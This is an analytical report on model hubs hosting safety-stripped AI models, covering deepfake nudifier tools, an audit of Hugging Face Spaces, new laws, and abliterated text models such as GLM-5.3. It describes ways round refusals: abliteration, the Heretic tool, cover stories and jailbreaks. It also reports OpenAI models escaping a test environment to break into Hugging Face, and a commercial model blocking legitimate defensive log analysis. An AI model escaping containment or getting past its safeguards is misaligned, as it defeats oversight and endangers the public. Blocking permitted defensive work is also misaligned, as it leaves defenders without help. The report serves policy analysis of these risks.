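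Hubs could use hashes, as the archivists do, to identify removed files. Civitai could share the hashes of files it has removed, and other hubs could automatically block exact copies, which have the same hashes. An uploader can get around this by changing a single byte, but the archivists would then have to update their index too. Child-protection groups already share hash lists of abuse images.

Hugging Face's rules did not fit these files well. As 404 Media noted, its content policy does not expressly forbid models that reproduce a real person's likeness. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone could use those for satire. The company's rule on nonconsensual sexual content most clearly covers pictures, and an add-on produces pictures only when someone runs it.

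A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of add-ons with openly pornographic file names that their makers had designed for use with pornographic image models. One depicted a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it.

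Transformer sent Hugging Face its list of addresses. The company removed some of the models but left others up, and it did not ban the few accounts responsible for much of the archive. Waiting for reports works badly against uploaders who disguise what they upload, and worse if the hub leaves their accounts open after a report.

### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, audited Hugging Face's browser demos, called Spaces, rather than downloads. Bouchaud and Semenzin carried out the three-part audit, *Unmoderated by Design*, and published it on July 28, 2026.

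They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The review covered only safeguards that a Space's author had written into its code, so it would not have counted a model's built-in refusals.

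The second part dealt with that gap. Bouchaud and Semenzin asked each of the nine models behind Hugging Face's top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, using one plain instruction and no tricks. Seven complied. The sample is small, but these were the models a visitor would find first.

For the third part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, with nothing to suggest a sexual purpose, and recorded people's requests for a week. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests, which an AI model sorted into categories.

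| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Recognisable people featured in only 3.6% of requests, so celebrity scandals give a misleading picture of who is at risk. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the others were real and how many were already AI-generated.

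The researchers are too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. To protect privacy they logged no accounts or addresses, so one persistent user could have sent dozens of requests, rewording each after the last one failed. People whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini had refused may also be especially likely to try an unknown demo. The researchers checked a sample of the AI model's classifications by hand but gave no error rate, and age is hard to judge from a picture. Even if half of the requests classified as involving minors were misclassified, the remaining two dozen or so in a week would be a serious finding for demos that nobody had promoted.

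The audit provides more evidence about demos than about safety-stripped models. Most of the leading image editors were general-purpose models that nobody had needed to strip of safeguards, so a rule against removing safeguards would not have covered them. Hugging Face also hosts models built specifically to undress people, and user posts that rate undressing tools on how well they preserve the victim's face. Both are much easier to ban under a rule about purpose.

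Demos on Spaces run on Hugging Face's service, and the company can switch one off for everybody. This also weakens the usual defence that hubs only store files.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan cited both statements in a letter to Delangue for the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, and asked which measures the company had tried.

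The claim is plausible if it means reading every request to 1.5 million Spaces, whose authors write their own code, but a hub need not do that. On August 5 Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce NCII. They had run it on Hugging Face, where it automatically found Spaces that can. Hugging Face could use a similar test to decide which Spaces must add a filter, starting with the most popular.

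### Who the new laws bind

Criminal law has traditionally dealt with the images and the people who make or share them. In July 2025 Transformer noted that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Since then lawmakers have moved to regulate the tools, but they differ on who should bear the legal duties.

**Australia** regulates model hubs through online safety standards in force since December 2024. These cover model distribution platforms as a category of service and require them to limit CSAM and pro-terror material. Hugging Face added the clause about minimising such risks to its terms after warnings from eSafety, which reported the change in November 2025. The company risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million if it learns of a breach and does not enforce the terms. This is the clearest case of a government changing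 a hub's rules for models, but it concerns child abuse and terrorism and does not require a hub to reject every model without refusals.

The **United Kingdom's** Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to create child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. Because the offence includes supply, it could also apply to a hub that knowingly kept such a model available. It does not cover general image models that someone could misuse. The bill has probably become law, because *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) described another of its measures as newly enacted in October. That measure gives platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate images, as a US law also does, but both deadlines apply only to the images, not to the models.

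**The European Union** amended its AI Act to ban, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban applies to a provider (the company or person who puts the system on the market) if the provider intended the system for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce. In the second case, the provider can avoid the ban by adding reasonable safeguards. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Euronews, 2026).

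The second situation matters most for open models. It extends the ban beyond purpose-built "nudifiers" to general-purpose providers, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out. An image editor without safeguards that reliably undresses people when asked could be illegal even if its maker never advertised that use. Someone who removes an image model's safeguards and offers the result to the public might become a provider too.

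The ban also applies to people who use such a system, but the AI Act generally exempts those acting privately. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then publishing them. Someone who makes one privately without sharing it may not be covered by either law.

It is much less clear that the ban binds a hub. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which adds other parts such as an interface. A Space fits the description of a system, but a file of weights or a LoRA add-on arguably does not. The provider of a Space would usually be the user who built it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to enforce the ban against the misuse of open-weight models as well. Stan (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the AI Forensics audit shows the ban failing to reach its intended target. Bouchaud and Semenzin themselves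 called the ban a step forward, while noting criticism that its wording is too narrow.

Hubs have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which can make a host liable if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission cited that law and the AI Act when it said it was examining the audit's findings. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had also referred the matter to the Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifying apps off their platforms, according to *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre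 en vigueur* (Euronews, 2026). Those questions concerned finished apps, which the classmates or colleagues of most victims would find more easily than a model on a hub.

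## Text models without refusals, 2025 to 2026: does hosting them add harm?

The number of abliterated language models, which are stripped of their refusals, rose on Hugging Face from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR. The figures come from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. Monthly uploads rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*. ThreatDown, which sells security software, also counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for some 6,000 models their uploaders had labelled abliterated, uncensored or similar.

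Download counts can overstate how many people use stripped models. A server that fetches a model every time it starts can add to the count each time, and one curious person may try ten models in an evening. The count of models is inflated too, because uploaders publish the same altered model in several file sizes to suit different computers, and other people then repackage those files. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the July total at more than 6,500, about 0.2% of everything on the hub. Even so, the figures show that stripped models are easy to find and that many people want them.

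### Six steps for judging added risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of open models. They had open weights in general in mind, but the steps also suit the narrower decision that a hub makes about one stripped copy. GLM-5.3 is a useful example. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, launched this open-weight model in August 2026, and it is unusually good at hacking. Applied to a stripped GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, the steps look like this:

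1. Identify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model and how. Suppose a criminal with little expertise wants working attacks on web browsers.
2. Establish the existing risk. Without the hosted copy, this person still has search engines, commercial chatbots, the original GLM-5.3 and tools for stripping it.
3. Consider existing defences. Browser makers fix flaws and send out updates, though not everyone installs them promptly.
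4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: how much more damage can the criminal do with the hosted copy, given those defences?
5. Ask how easily defenders could handle the new risk. They can use the same model to find flaws first, but someone still has to write and install each fix.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here is that the criminal can pay for the hardware but could not have stripped the model.

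Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two threats and judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated hacking and considerable for NCII. The hacking judgment is out of date because models have since become much better at hacking. Most of the disagreement about stripped models concerns the framework's fourth step, where the answer depends heavily on what one compares the hosted copy with.

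### Compared with a web search

People who defend stripped models often say that the information is online anyway. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, tested this claim in a 2026 pilot. Its researchers sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They also ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person would find in a similar time, and judged how much the model had added.

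About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a search would return. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources. Nine produced content accurate and detailed enough to act on.

This is good evidence that a language model can do more than speed up a search of public sources. However, the graders judged only written answers, so the result doesn't show how many people could carry them out. We also learn little about stripped models in particular, because only two of the 27 models were stripped. At least 13 of the 15 that went beyond public sources therefore still had their refusals.

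Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, is more worried about encouragement than about instructions. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly praise, which could push an isolated person further. Search engines don't do this, but ordinary chatbots sometimes do, and Hunter was giving his impression, not a measured comparison of stripped and unstripped models.

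### Compared with models that still refuse

Refusals are a weaker barrier than they appear. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two stripped models, both available from mainstream hubs, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

For a user willing to tell one lie, using a stripped model raised compliance from 42% to roughly 90% or more. The difference varies by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so stripping removes a real obstacle there. They complied with about two thirds of requests about operational security, planning and autonomous operations, so stripping adds much less in those areas.

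The true difference between stripped and ordinary models is probably smaller than the pilot suggests, because the pilot counted only the first answer to a single prompt. A persistent user would try again and get more out of an ordinary model. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list, and its two stripped models are too few to represent thousands.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support the same conclusion. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of getting around the model's refusals in simulated attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, in 50 attempts each, a cover story worked 64% of the time, a second method that left the weights unchanged worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time. Someone with the ordinary GLM-5.3 can therefore already get past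 its refusals in most attempts. Stripping the refusals makes the model comply more reliably, which matters most to an attacker who wants to automate thousands of requests without watching each one.

The methods failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. A stripped GLM-5.3 adds a great deal of risk compared with those models, but so does the original GLM-5.3 that Z.ai published. This comparison is therefore an argument about open weights, and it would still hold if a hub deleted every stripped copy.

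Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Vonk notes that Anthropic profits from the idea that closed models are safer. Anthropic's most striking result was that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, did so in 56.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no rival product to sell, also called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", according to Vonk, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI's scores differ from Anthropic's partly because CAISI took the best of three tries and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks, across all attempts. Anthropic's warning about the model's ability is therefore sound, though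 GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos probably overstates how capable it is.

Fasano and colleagues also wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That is a little unfair to Z.ai, which held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the delay did not produce refusals that could last once the weights were released.

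### Compared with stripping the original

A hub's decision matters most here. If Hugging Face deleted every safety-stripped copy but kept the originals, users could still download an original and strip it themselves.

Abliterating a small model is now very easy because Heretic, a free tool, automates the process. A user types two lines of instructions, and the process can take a few minutes, according to WYSU. A hosted copy saves users some time and the small effort of learning to use the tool.

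For large models, however, a hosted copy probably helps users more by reducing the expertise they need than by saving them money. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove refusals from GLM-5.3 and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. But running GLM-5.3 requires data-centre hardware, which is expensive to rent or buy, so another $1,200 may not deter anyone who can already run it.

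Hosting may add the most harm when it helps groups that can afford to run a model but have no machine learning specialist. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash runs on hardware that costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026). A small criminal group could afford that. A stripped copy appeared on Hugging Face within about a week of the model's release, and its makers report that it refused none of a standard set of 320 harmful requests.

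Stripped models are also available outside Hugging Face. Abliteration.ai sells online access to a stripped GLM-5.3, which it markets to security teams and defence contractors on its page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. A paid service can at least cut off customers, although this one advertises that it retains no data by default.

### Evidence of actual misuse

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not separate safety-stripped models from ordinary chatbots or show whether an attack would have failed without AI.

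Most reports about stripped models themselves are anecdotes. WYSU reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Both cases show interest from people who might cause harm, but neither shows a completed crime.

Criminals have also bought chatbots that sellers advertised as free of limits. The best known is WormGPT, which appeared in 2023. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, the same open model that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan, and shut it down that August. Other people kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions and found that one ran on Grok, xAI's commercial model, and the other on Mixtral, Mistral's open-weight model. Both sellers had jailbroken the model,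 using instructions to get around its refusals. Kaspersky, another security company, found websites that offered WormGPT but appeared to be scams. FraudGPT, which went on sale in the summer of 2023, is harder to assess because early reports relied largely on its seller's advertising.

None of these products needed a stripped model from a hub. ThreatDown also describes criminal marketplaces that resell access to legitimate frontier models, which suggests that some criminals would rather have a better model with refusals than a worse one without. This preference could change as open models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

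By October 6, 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Later that month, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise.

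Lambert was right to reconsider, but the disclosures are weak evidence about whether hosting models on hubs adds harm. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and defenders using closed models may have found many of the disclosed flaws. The earlier absence of attributed attacks was also weak evidence, since investigators can seldom tell from malicious code which model wrote it.

A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing computer systems. Better security would help regardless of what hubs do, but it takes time, and delaying bad actors' access by even a few months helps people who are still fixing flaws.

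### The case for hosting them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine", and he compares AI to a search engine that criminals will use along with everyone else. His main argument, as he told NPR, is that a handful of companies decide what their models may discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

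He has a point about unequal access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vonk adds that Anthropic and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off, a form the public cannot get.

But this is mainly an argument for open weights and for tools like Heretic, which Weidmann is working to keep available in case hubs take down abliterated models. If stripping is as easy as he has made it, a ban on hosted copies would do little to hinder legitimate users and would stop few criminals. Both sides stress how easy stripping is, but the easier it is, the less a hub's policy on the copies matters. The policy matters more for large models, which few people on either side can strip well.

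Safeguards can block defensive security work. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information about the test. Hugging Face's security team gave the attack logs to a commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. ThreatDown notes that this also kept the sensitive logs inside the company.

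*When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the breach as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. It is one, but it does not support hosting stripped copies, because GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's ordinary release and ThreatDown's account gives no sign that anyone had to strip it first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's safeguards and security performance as mixed, so its refusals may simply have been less strict. The breach also supports improving commercial models' safeguards, for example by letting verified incident responders get past them.

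A defender has a better argument for a stripped model when the ordinary open model also refuses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with catching bad actors and with security research. Hunter suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. These needs are real, but the people who have them work for organisations that can identify themselves. If a hub required approval for access, they would have to send an email or two, but the requirement would be a much greater burden for a hobbyist who wants privacy.

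### The October removal and Nvidia's purchase

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it "for offensive cyber". A month later Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site. Users had to accept conditions to get it, and in the uploader's own tests it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts still offered models marketed for attacks. One described its version of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

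The removal fits the company's ban on content designed for attacks, but the company left up a model with almost the same sales pitch, which is inconsistent with that ban. Even consistent enforcement would have a limited effect, because a rule about purpose relies heavily on what uploaders write, and they can delete three words from a model's name without changing its weights.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but distinguished that from offering finished copies to everyone, which is the right distinction for a hub to consider. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." When Arditi and colleagues played down the added risk in 2024, open models were much worse at hacking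 than they are now.

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended an NCITE demonstration of abliterated models. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market", but people get the models from Hugging Face and the tools from GitHub, two well-known companies that a legislature could regulate. Australia already requires hubs to limit pro-terror material, which could cover a text model that readily helps to plan an attack.

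Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, wants duties for everyone between a published model and its user, including model repositories. His most specific proposal is that companies that run models for other people should check customers who use stripped models at scale. He says less about what repositories should do. He supports open weights, and asks developers to try stripping their own models before release and publish the results.

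Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). About $11.9 billion of this is for stockholders and up to $1 billion is for retaining employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). The purchase still needs regulators' approval, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it is expected to close in the first half of 2027.

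Huang promised that the hub would go on supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", but did not mention stripped ones. Nvidia also warned investors that government restrictions on open models could affect the platform. Because of its size, Nvidia has more to lose from a lawsuit or a scandal than Hugging Face does alone. Nvidia could remove stripped models even if no new law required it, much as Civitai stopped hosting models of real people under pressure from payment companies.
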